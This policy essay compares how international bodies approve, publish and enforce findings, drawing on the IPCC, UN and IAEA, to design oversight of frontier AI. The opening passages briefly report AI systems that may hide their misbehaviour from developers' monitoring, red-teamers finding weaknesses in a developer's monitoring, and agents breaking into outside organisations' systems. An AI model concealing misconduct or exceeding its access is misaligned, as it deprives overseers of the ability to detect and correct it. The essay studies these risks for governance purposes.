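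Even a common form would not reveal incidents that companies leave out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its best-known breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that claim. If the number is roughly right, people outside the company had a very incomplete picture.

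Developers may also miss incidents. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. Later that month it published a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A company with poor monitoring could therefore report very few incidents in good faith, and look safer than a rival that searches harder.

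The oversight body should have ways to learn about incidents that do not depend on the developer's own reports. Organisations whose systems a model has entered could report directly to it, and so could the developer's employees, with legal protection from dismissal. Its staff could also check random samples of the developer's logs for events that should have been reported. The developer would have to keep the logs for perhaps two years, in a place where neither its models nor its managers could alter them without detection. This storage would be expensive. Because the logs would contain customers' private conversations, inspectors would have to search them on site with names removed.

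## Approving and publishing findings

After evaluators test a model and search the logs, they write up what they found, and anyone who can edit the draft may be able to remove a finding that the developer failed to hide. Removing a finding is much easier if disputed sentences are dropped by default, because objectors then only have to keep objecting, whereas they would have to persuade others to delete a sentence that stays in by default.

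### How the IPCC approves a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets scientists write long reports and governments approve the short summaries that most people read. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report goes through six stages:

1. Experts draft an outline, and governments decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses among them and can add others.
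3. The authors write a first draft, mostly from published research. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts comment on a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who work with the authors on the comments.
5. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Governments meet to approve the summary line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording.

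Authors attend the IPCC's final approval meeting. Governments can question the wording and the choice of findings, but they cannot alter scientific facts or add statements that contradict the science, according to Energy Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* (2014). The rule on approving summaries is weaker, providing only that the coordinating lead authors, who oversee the chapters, "should be consulted" to ensure that the summary matches the report. Founders who copy the IPCC should state explicitly that authors can refuse a change their evidence does not support, because governments may ignore a custom when it becomes inconvenient.

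Approval is only the last of several chances governments have to influence the text. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on these meetings, traces their influence to the election of the bureau, the outline and the nomination of authors. An AI body that abolished line-by-line approval but let governments choose the authors would still face much of the same pressure.

### What governments cut in 2014

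In April 2014, representatives of 107 countries met in Berlin for six days to approve the summary of an IPCC report on limiting climate change, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The summary was 33 pages long. Knopf (2014) reports that 235 authors from 58 countries had written the full report of more than 2,000 pages, which 900 experts reviewed.

Someone had leaked an earlier draft, so outsiders could see what changed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, found that governments had deleted or modified several paragraphs and figures. Material that sorted countries into four income groups was among the most conspicuous cuts. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary* cites newspaper reports that developing countries objected to graphs of emission trends. They feared that industrialised countries,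 which they hold historically responsible for climate change, would use the graphs to reopen the question of who should bear the burden. Rich countries, including the United States, also raised objections.

People who had worked on the report disagreed about what went wrong. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, wrote that officials had "mutilated" the summary. He accused a Saudi-led coalition of trying to hide its contribution to rising emissions, as King reported in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*.

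Other authors published their accounts in the journal *Science*. David Victor, writing with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, complained that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists consider robust after years of work (Carbon Brief, 2014). Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha examined the political implications of how authors present data. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group that wrote the report, blamed the way facts and values become entangled when science informs policy more than he blamed procedure, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

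The income groups illustrate Edenhofer's point. The UN's 1992 climate treaty put the heaviest duties on a fixed list of developed countries. A chart with a separate group for "upper middle income" countries draws attention to China, which was not on that list. An accurate chart can still favour one side of a negotiation, so the governments that objected were not necessarily denying the science. But readers of the summary still lost useful information.

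The authors can therefore refuse to add a false sentence, but they can't stop governments from deleting a true one. The deleted material remained in the full report. The blog post *Chapter 5 and the Summary for Policy Makers* (2014) points out that the IPCC also publishes a technical summary that researchers write by themselves. The main damage was that fewer people would see the findings.

An AI body with the same procedure could expect the same trouble. If its experts drew a chart that sorted containment failures by the developer's home country, the United States and China might insist on removing it even if they accepted every number in it.

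Consensus makes such deletions likely even if most governments are reasonable. Suppose each of the 107 governments in Berlin had an independent 1% chance of finding a given sentence unacceptable. The chance that all of them would accept it is 0.99¹⁰⁷, or about 34%. In practice, fewer sentences are deleted than this suggests, because governments object in blocs and often accept vaguer wording instead.

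### The errors and the review of 2010

Line-by-line approval does not guarantee that a report is accurate, because it may not cover the whole report. In 2007, a chapter of an IPCC report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no proper scientific basis. Governments had accepted this long chapter without negotiating its wording. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, after it had become an international embarrassment.

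The IPCC then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review its procedures, as Hicks and Ward describe. The council's report, published that August, found that the authors had not dealt adequately with reviewers' comments on the glacier claim. It recommended stronger review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest, and clearer rules on uncertainty and on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also recommended that governments send written comments on the summary before the approval meetings, to shorten them. The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures in response, and those written comments are now a standard stage.

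The changes helped make the process more transparent. The IPCC now publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses after it finalises a report. But errors still get through. In September 2014, the IPCC (2014) told governments that it had found a new set of errors in the summary they had approved in Berlin. Governments at these meetings mostly look for sentences that could hurt them, so they can easily miss a wrong number that hurts nobody.

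### Whether approval binds governments

The main argument for approval is that governments find it harder to reject a document they have agreed to. A country's negotiators will struggle to dismiss a summary as the opinion of a few foreign scientists if its own officials have accepted every sentence. The IPCC (2021) maintains that government endorsement underpins a report's authority.

A government can approve a finding and later decline to endorse it. In October 2018, IPCC members approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait prevented the UN's climate conference from "welcoming" the report. Their earlier approval probably made this position more awkward.

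Approval also takes time. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In late 2025, governments could not agree on a timetable for the next reports. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that many wanted them finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted governments to have longer to read the drafts. Some of those asking for more time may sincerely need it, especially governments with few climate experts, but a long review also lets a government delay a finding without disputing it.

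### Giving the chair the last word

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, uses almost the opposite procedure. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. An interim edition appeared in May 2024.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the interim edition was written. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment on drafts and record dissenting views, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full editorial control. Ireland's representative used the right to dissent and published a short note of concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Readers could therefore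 see the objection, but Ireland could not force a change in the report's tone.

This procedure protects the text well against individual governments, but makes it depend heavily on one person's judgement. The British government set the rules alone, so it decided who would have that power. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Pouget and colleagues add that the interim edition relied on published sources and had no way to use companies' confidential data.

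The preliminary report of the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Governments that find this claim in both reports therefore do not have two independent confirmations of it.

### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The UN Panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members met for three days in person and more than 60 times online. They had "full discretion" over the content, and no government had to approve it. Three staff members from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on substance. Nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs.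 The report's account of the process mentions no outside review before publication, though the panel planned to consult external experts afterwards.

States still limited what the panel could write about. The resolution that created it excludes military AI, so the report leaves that subject out, along with risks from chemical and biological technologies where they concern the military.

The report presents "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for smoothing over disagreement, since its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreements. They misquote the sentence as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger claim. The actual wording allows for disagreement but does not show whether there was any. It is also fairly standard, as an earlier UN advisory body used nearly the same words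 in *Governing AI for Humanity*, and the Carnegie paper has a similar disclaimer.

The criticism is still largely right. A reader cannot tell whether one member rejected a finding or 15 did, which makes a big difference to how much to doubt it. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its definition of consensus, its procedure for handling minority views, and summaries of its meetings. They also want it to state its confidence in each finding in consistent terms, as the IPCC does.

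The report does acknowledge uncertainty in the research. It cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that showed almost no effect. It also lists seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. But these passages describe disagreements between studies and don't show where the panel's own members differed over what the studies mean.

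Wording that everyone can accept may also leave out something important. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The definition mentions neither the people who build these systems nor the objectives they choose. The panel evidently knew that developers mattered, because its report elsewhere identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of some harms.

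Tucker and colleagues' other main complaint is that the report's claims about AI's abilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are improving. The report itself warns that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share.

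This criticism seems partly fair. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI and Scale AI, neither of which develops frontier models. But OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI. These ties don't make the scores wrong, and excluding everything connected to a developer would leave the panel with little recent evidence. The panel could instead state beside each important figure who produced it, who paid for it and whether anyone independent has repeated the result.

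The panel's best answer to its critics, found in the report itself, is that its members had about three months, called the result preliminary, and committed to revising it. The first comprehensive report, due in 2027, will be a fairer test of whether they can show their disagreements.

### The Oxford proposal

The Oxford researchers who wanted a main committee of experts without ties to industry or government also suggested a way to involve governments without letting any one of them block a report. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published the plan in April 2025. It would work as follows:

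1. The UN General Assembly elects a council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region gets three or four seats, and the rest are open to all. By custom, the council would always include the leading AI countries.
2. The Secretary-General proposes 15 to 20 experts for the main committee, and the council approves them for renewable two-year terms. The ban on ties covers current employees and well-paid consultants, but not former employees.
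3. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside specialists, report every six months. They cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and development goals. Each group publishes its report as a preliminary draft once its members approve it.
4. The expert committee combines the groups' work into an annual report. It decides by consensus, but the report should include every credible position.
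5. Any state on the council can add a footnote that records its dissent. Changing the experts' words requires a two-thirds majority.
6. The council approves the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds.

The advisory councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed. Morse and colleagues compare the states' footnotes to reservations, which let a country accept a treaty while objecting to one part of it. These researchers depart from the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report leaves little time for negotiation and AI raises a wider range of issues than other scientific panels cover.

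The footnotes have a precedent in the IPCC's rules for technical papers, which draw on existing reports. Governments comment on these papers but do not approve them. If the final text does not adequately reflect a differing view from those comments, the IPCC can put that view in a footnote.

With 40 states, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes, so a government that wants to delete an embarrassing chart would need 26 allies, whereas under consensus it needs none. A footnote that names an objecting country also hurts it politically, because journalists will ask why it objected. The working groups publish their drafts before the council sees the annual report, so readers could easily spot a deletion.

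The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the same two-thirds rule applies to approving the whole report, so 14 states could refuse to approve it until the experts removed the chart. Second, the experts' text is the default for adoption, but the proposal does not explain what happens if the vote fails. A fixed publication date would solve this problem, because if the council had not approved the report by then, it would be published with a note saying so.

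The other weakness is that 27 states can overrule the experts on a matter of fact. IPCC authors, by contrast, can refuse a change that contradicts their evidence. The founders of an AI body could require both a two-thirds vote and written confirmation from the authors that the evidence supports the new wording.

### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Time needed | Who can change the text | What happens to a disputed sentence |
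|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years for a full cycle | Member governments, by consensus, in the summary | It usually becomes vaguer or disappears |
| International AI Safety Report, interim edition | About six months | The chair | The chair decides, and a country can record its dissent |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | Three to four months | The panel's 40 members | The panel had published no rule by July 2026 |
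| Oxford proposal | One year | 27 of 40 states | It stays, and a state can add a footnote |

The IPCC's procedure is far too slow for frontier AI, because developers would have replaced the models in a report several times before it appeared. Experts can work much faster without government approval. The UN Panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents without it, about ten weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Oweke notes that such briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. An error in one could harm the panel's reputation as badly as the glacier claim harmed the IPCC's.

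Giving experts full control of the text best protects it from governments, but governments can still pressure the experts. The UN Panel depends on governments for its survival and for its members' reappointment. Governments have less need for such pressure under the IPCC's procedure, because they can object to individual sentences.

The IPCC is better placed than the UN Panel to get governments to use its work. Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policy. The UN Panel is closer to isolation than the IPCC or its biodiversity counterpart. A government that dislikes the UN Panel's reports can truthfully say it never agreed to them.

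Governments sometimes act on reports they did not approve. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN used the review in its own work because it was good and relevant. It is too early to know whether governments will treat the UN Panel's reports the same way.

### Two reports instead of one

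Pouget and colleagues think that no single report can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they recommend two. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments deeply involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing its questions.

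The independent report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues consider three: the network of national AI safety institutes, which has the closest contact with developers but few members; the OECD, which has long published annual reports but whose members are mostly rich countries; and the International Science Council, which is less politically contentious but has less secure funding. The UN could formally request the independent report as evidence for its own. Neither report should have to wait for the other, so that a dispute among governments doesn't also delay the scientists.

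States went against this advice when they made the UN Panel a scientist-led process inside the UN. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a process might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The warning about dilution looks wrong so far, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report gives catastrophic risk too much space. The American vote against the panel's members gives more support to the warning about legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues did accept that if the world could have only one report, a scientific one led by the UN was probably the most viable choice.

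Having two reports lets governments quote whichever suits them. It also requires twice as many qualified authors, and few people understand frontier models well enough to write either report. If the same scientists wrote both, the two might well contain the same mistakes.

A single body could get many of the same benefits by reversing the IPCC's order. Its experts would publish their full report and their own summary on a fixed date. Governments would then have, say, three months to negotiate a shorter statement of the findings they all accept. Since the experts' version would already be public, everyone could see what the governments had left out. Some governments might lose interest in negotiating once they could no longer influence the headlines, but those that agreed to the statement would still find it harder to reject the findings later.

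This would suit an assessment of published research, but not the result of testing a particular model, which may be urgent. Governments should have no vote on whether a safeguard failed. The evaluators could give the developer two weeks to point out factual errors and details that would help an attacker, then decide for themselves what to change and publish the developer's reply beside their finding. If the model posed an immediate danger, they would need to warn governments on the first day.

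## Acting on an adverse finding

Founders of international bodies usually let one organ establish the facts, such as that a model's safeguards failed or that a state hid an incident, and another decide how to respond once those findings are published. Nuclear inspectors can determine whether a country's records match its plutonium, but the decision to block its oil exports depends on who would suffer and how its government might retaliate, which inspectors have no special skill in judging. The separation also gives governments somewhat less reason to pressure inspectors, because inspectors cannot punish anyone.

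The drawback is that the second organ may do nothing. The offender then suffers only embarrassment, and other governments learn that they could do the same without being punished.

### Reporting a state to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, if the Board finds a state in breach, it must report the breach to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can withdraw the agency's technical help and recommend that members suspend the state's rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them.

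On 1 April 1993, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach for refusing to admit inspectors to two undeclared sites and referred it to the UN Security Council, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Six weeks later, the Council called on North Korea to comply but threatened no penalty. A United Nations document records that thirteen members voted in favour and China and Pakistan abstained. China could have vetoed the resolution, so its sponsors had good reason to keep it mild.

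The United States then persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal between the two countries, inspectors stayed to monitor North Korea's frozen plutonium programme. RFE/RL (2003) took this as a sign that diplomacy may work before the Council needs to act strongly. But the inspectors never found out whether North Korea had declared all its nuclear material, and an IAEA report for January 2003 recorded "no tangible progress" on that question in ten years. PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003) reported that the Board referred North Korea again that February. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

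The first referral of Iran, in February 2006, had a stronger result. China and Russia were willing to put some pressure on Iran, and in December the Council voted unanimously to impose sanctions. Further rounds followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks probably hurt it more than the UN's sanctions did, but the UN's sanctions made those restrictions easier to justify.

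The second referral came on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the June 2025 finding it built on. The statute requires a report but sets no deadline. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Escalates Iran Crisis, Refers Tehran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that 23 of the Board's 35 members voted for the referral. China, Russia and Niger voted against. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the move as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto new sanctions. They could not stop the Council from discussing it, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Members approved a meeting by 11 votes to 2, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026).

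So the referral produced little beyond a public hearing on 27 October. The agency reported on 13 November that Iran had supplied no information about its declared material and facilities except for the Bushehr power station (published by the Iranian site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). War and American threats had given Iran other reasons to keep inspectors out, and sanctions might not have persuaded it to let them in. But the Board referred Iran to the Council twice, and the Council's responses differed mainly according to whether China and Russia wanted to protect Iran.

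The United States and China could each veto any Security Council measure against their own companies, which nearly rules out using the Council for AI.

The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions, but none could use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. China and Russia could not block the move, but they rejected it as unlawful, which will have weakened its effect.

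### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

In Syria, the veto both prevented punishment and ended an investigation. From 2014, an OPCW mission examined whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, but its mandate did not let it say who was responsible. In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Over two years, the investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

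In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the early findings. That October, the investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for releasing sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected that they had not visited the site and had relied on evidence collected in opposition-held territory. These were reasonable objections to the method, and better procedures might have answered them. But Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, including a 30-day extension that 12 of the Security Council's 15 members supported. The mandate expired in November.

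Other states then moved the job to an organisation without a veto. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds majority, to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign such a task. The team set up to do this blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks in its first three reports, published between 2020 and 2023. It shares its evidence with a UN body that prepares criminal cases.

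In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. Syria still had to meet all its obligations, including admitting inspectors. Suspending a member's rights is better than expelling it, because expulsion would also free it from the rules. But the suspension did not persuade the government to correct its declaration.

The 2018 vote preserved the power to establish who was responsible, but a new team did not start work until 19 months after the old investigation ended. An AI body could avoid such a gap if its founding text gave evaluators permanent authority to name the developer and state responsible for an incident. If the mandate needs renewal every year, a government that dislikes a finding has a chance to prevent later ones by opposing renewal.

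### Help before penalties in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It deals with most breaches by helping the country that committed them:

1. A country reports its own difficulty, or another country or the secretariat raises the matter.
2. A committee of ten states, two from each of five regions, examines the case. A state that is involved in a case cannot help to write the recommendation on it.
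3. The committee usually recommends a plan with yearly targets, and often technical or financial help.
4. All the parties meet and decide. They can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights such as trading with other members. In practice they seek consensus, and they have seldom gone beyond cautions.

In 1995, Russia and four other eastern European countries told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that they would miss the deadline for ending production of CFCs, chemicals then used in refrigerators and aerosols. The parties made foreign funding conditional on better data from Russia and restricted its CFC exports, over its objection. Donors and the World Bank later paid to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Russia might well have hidden the problem if admitting it had led straight to a penalty.

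Members treated states outside the protocol more harshly. They stopped buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990, stopped selling to them in 1993, and restricted imports of products containing the chemicals. Non-members were exempt if they could show they met the same limits. These rules reduced the advantage of staying out, because a country could not profit by supplying members that had cut production. The rules seem to have influenced exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992.

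Every UN member eventually joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because a fund for poorer countries has also provided more than $4 billion, those countries had an extra ten years to comply, and manufacturers developed affordable substitutes. The protocol addressed an easier problem than AI oversight, because no government saw CFCs as a source of national power.

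The procedure also depends heavily on what countries report. In 2018, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Later measurements traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. China's government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists had used instruments outside China to detect a breach that the committee had missed when relying on paperwork. Atmospheric measurements can't reveal a hidden AI model, so oversight bodies have to rely on reports from hacked organisations and employees for much of their evidence.

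### Choosing a response, and who decides

An AI body could use all of these responses if it assigned the decision on each one to the people best placed to make it. The voting rules below are suggestions.

| Response | Who decides | Vote | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The evaluators | None | Any confirmed finding |
| Help | A small committee of states, without the state concerned | Simple majority | A regulator that lacks staff or testing skill |
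| Suspension of voting rights | All members | Two-thirds of votes cast | A state that hides incidents or blocks evaluators |
| Loss of market access | Each government, under its own law | None at the body | A developer that leaves a dangerous fault unrepaired |
| Referral to national regulators and the General Assembly | Automatic after 60 days | Two-thirds of the council to stop it | A fault that threatens people in other countries |

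Automatic referral copies the reversed vote in the Iran deal. The World Trade Organization made a similar change in 1995. Under the older trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Now the members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, though a government can still delay adoption by appealing. For AI, a host state would need to persuade two-thirds of the council to stop a referral, whereas an ordinary veto would let it stop one alone.

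Help is more useful to a poor country's regulator than to a rich developer. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may need a deadline to isolate its test environment, but it does not need a grant. Publicity and help are also the easiest responses for members to agree on within a year, because neither requires them to punish a powerful state. Publicity can have more effect than it appears to, as it did when banks reacted to the FATF's lists and foreign regulators reacted to ICAO's safety concerns.

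### Macron's condition for market access

Macron's idea of making market access conditional on the Paris Call's principles is attractive because no country can veto another's decision about what it buys.

A condition on market access has more force when larger economies apply it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the first six signatories as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, which together produce roughly 7% of the world's economic output. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and its sales are proportional to the size of each economy. It would lose about $3.5 billion a year by leaving those six markets, so it would leave if complying cost more than that. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada together produce about a quarter of world output, so leaving their markets would lose it about $12.5 billion. France could not impose the condition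 alone, because the EU decides trade policy for its members. The EU could use its AI Act, which lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the law.

Buyers also have to be willing to go without the product. In June 2026, Macron asked Washington for more access after the US directive cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to provide it. A government that has just asked for one model will struggle to make a credible threat to refuse the next. Developers may also withhold their models before a government refuses them, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024 over regulatory uncertainty.

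A contract may be more useful to a small country than a ban. allAfrica reports that Mottley wants the right to stop using a model to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is too small a market to change how a developer trains its models, but it could insist on such a clause for government purchases, especially if several Caribbean states bought together.

It is less clear what anyone would check. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers that sign the Paris Call promise to give independent experts access, disclose their models' known risks, set up ways to shut the models down and strengthen internal oversight. An inspector could test a shutdown mechanism and count refused requests for access, but "stronger" internal oversight could mean almost anything. The common evaluation framework that Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*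 (2026) promises does not exist yet, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories share no limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complains that the declaration lacks enforcement. Macron's condition would add some, but if it required only a signature, a careful company that refused to sign would lose its customers, while a careless one could keep them by signing. Google and Meta had not signed at the launch, so the condition would initially have excluded both, however safe their models were.

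Trade law supports the same conclusion. WTO rules generally restrict import bans and discrimination between members but allow exceptions to protect human life and essential security. In the closest precedent, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require boats to protect sea turtles. It accepted the ban's purpose but objected that the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own rules and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. After the United States agreed to accept comparable programmes, the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

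A lawful condition for AI would therefore probably require a model to pass a published test, apply equally to domestic companies, and accept equivalent tests from elsewhere. It should not depend on whether a company or its government signed a declaration. Because customers mostly use frontier models as online services, a government's obligations also depend on which services it promised to open to foreign suppliers. A government could invoke national security, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that WTO panels can review such claims.

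Members of the ozone treaty considered banning goods that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would run into the same difficulty.

American retaliation may worry governments more than a WTO case. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so disputes can go without a final ruling. The United States can impose tariffs within weeks, and in August 2025 Trump threatened them against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large group of buyers acting together would be harder to punish.

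### Would penalties make developers less honest?

Critics of letting an oversight body impose penalties argue that people tell an examiner less when the answer could cost them money. Experience in aviation supports this argument. In 1975, the US aviation regulator set up a scheme for pilots to report mistakes, but pilots had reason to fear an agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental, non-criminal violations that pilots report within ten days. The scheme has since collected more than two million reports.

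Iran is a weaker example. In Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, Iranian diplomats call the Board's findings unlawful and say that normal inspections "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances". Adverse findings did not make Iran more open, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the bombing.

States and companies can ignore an oversight body if its findings have no consequences for them. North Korea did so for a decade after the UN Security Council's mild resolution of 1993. An AI developer in a close race is similarly tempted, because fixing a fault may delay a release by weeks, while a critical report may bring a few days of bad publicity.

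The two sides are partly arguing about different conduct. An AI body could protect a developer that promptly reports an accident and repairs the fault, and penalize only concealment and refusal to act. The penalty for concealment has to reflect the chance that it goes undetected. If reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million in delays and lost sales, and outsiders would discover a hidden incident 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make reporting less expensive on average than hiding. If better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the penalty would only need to exceed $40 million.

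This protection should cover the report but should not stop governments from acting on the danger it describes. If a developer promptly admits that its model can break into hospitals' systems, governments may still have to keep the model off the market until it is safe. Developers will see that as a punishment, even if the rules don't define it as one, and some will stay silent to avoid it. The incident register should therefore be in a separate office, as NASA's is. That office should pass on the technical warning but not the confidential statements that staff made to explain it. Regulators could then act on the fault but would have to gather their own evidence before fining anyone.

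## Checking whether a body is independent in practice

After a year or two of work, an oversight body has a record of what it examined, published, left out and corrected. That record is much better evidence of its independence than its founding rules are. Political scientists have tried to measure both the rules and the practice.

### Scoring the rules

Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, observed that many theories assume these organisations have some independence from states, but that nobody had properly defined or measured it. They identified design features that make an institution more independent, wrote rules for coding them, and applied the rules to regional integration arrangements, such as trade blocs. This kind of scoring mostly requires reading founding documents, so founders can do it before a body starts work.

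Deciding which features to count is harder. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* used data on 175 agencies worldwide to test whether the features usually counted reflect a single underlying quality. Two of them, how an agency's executives are appointed and the scope of its powers, were unrelated to that quality. Appointments still matter because a government can protect an agency well in other ways and still choose its head freely, which a total score would hide.

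### Comparing the rules with what happens

Ranjit Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, scored 53 organisations twice, once on their written rules and once on their practice. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, extended the work to 54 institutions and ratings from 2008 to 2018. For the score on practice, he surveyed senior officials and read the organisations' accounts. The 2023 version runs from 0 to 6:

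- An institution gets one point each if its staff propose new policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda.
- It gets a point if the governing body decides by majority, half a point for a supermajority and nothing for unanimity. It loses these points if members have unequal votes.
- It gets up to one point for the share of its contributions that comes from outside governments, and up to one for the share of its income that it earns itself.

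Suppose an organisation's rules give staff all three tasks, provide for majority voting with equal votes, and permit both kinds of outside income. It scores 6 on paper. But if its members decide everything by consensus, and it gets 20% of its contributions from outside governments and earns 10% of its income, it scores 3.3 in practice.

Lall measured performance using donors' assessments of how well each institution achieved results and managed its money, strategy and knowledge. The 2017 article used ratings by Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the book added ratings by a network of donor governments. The donors agreed fairly well about which institutions were doing a good job.

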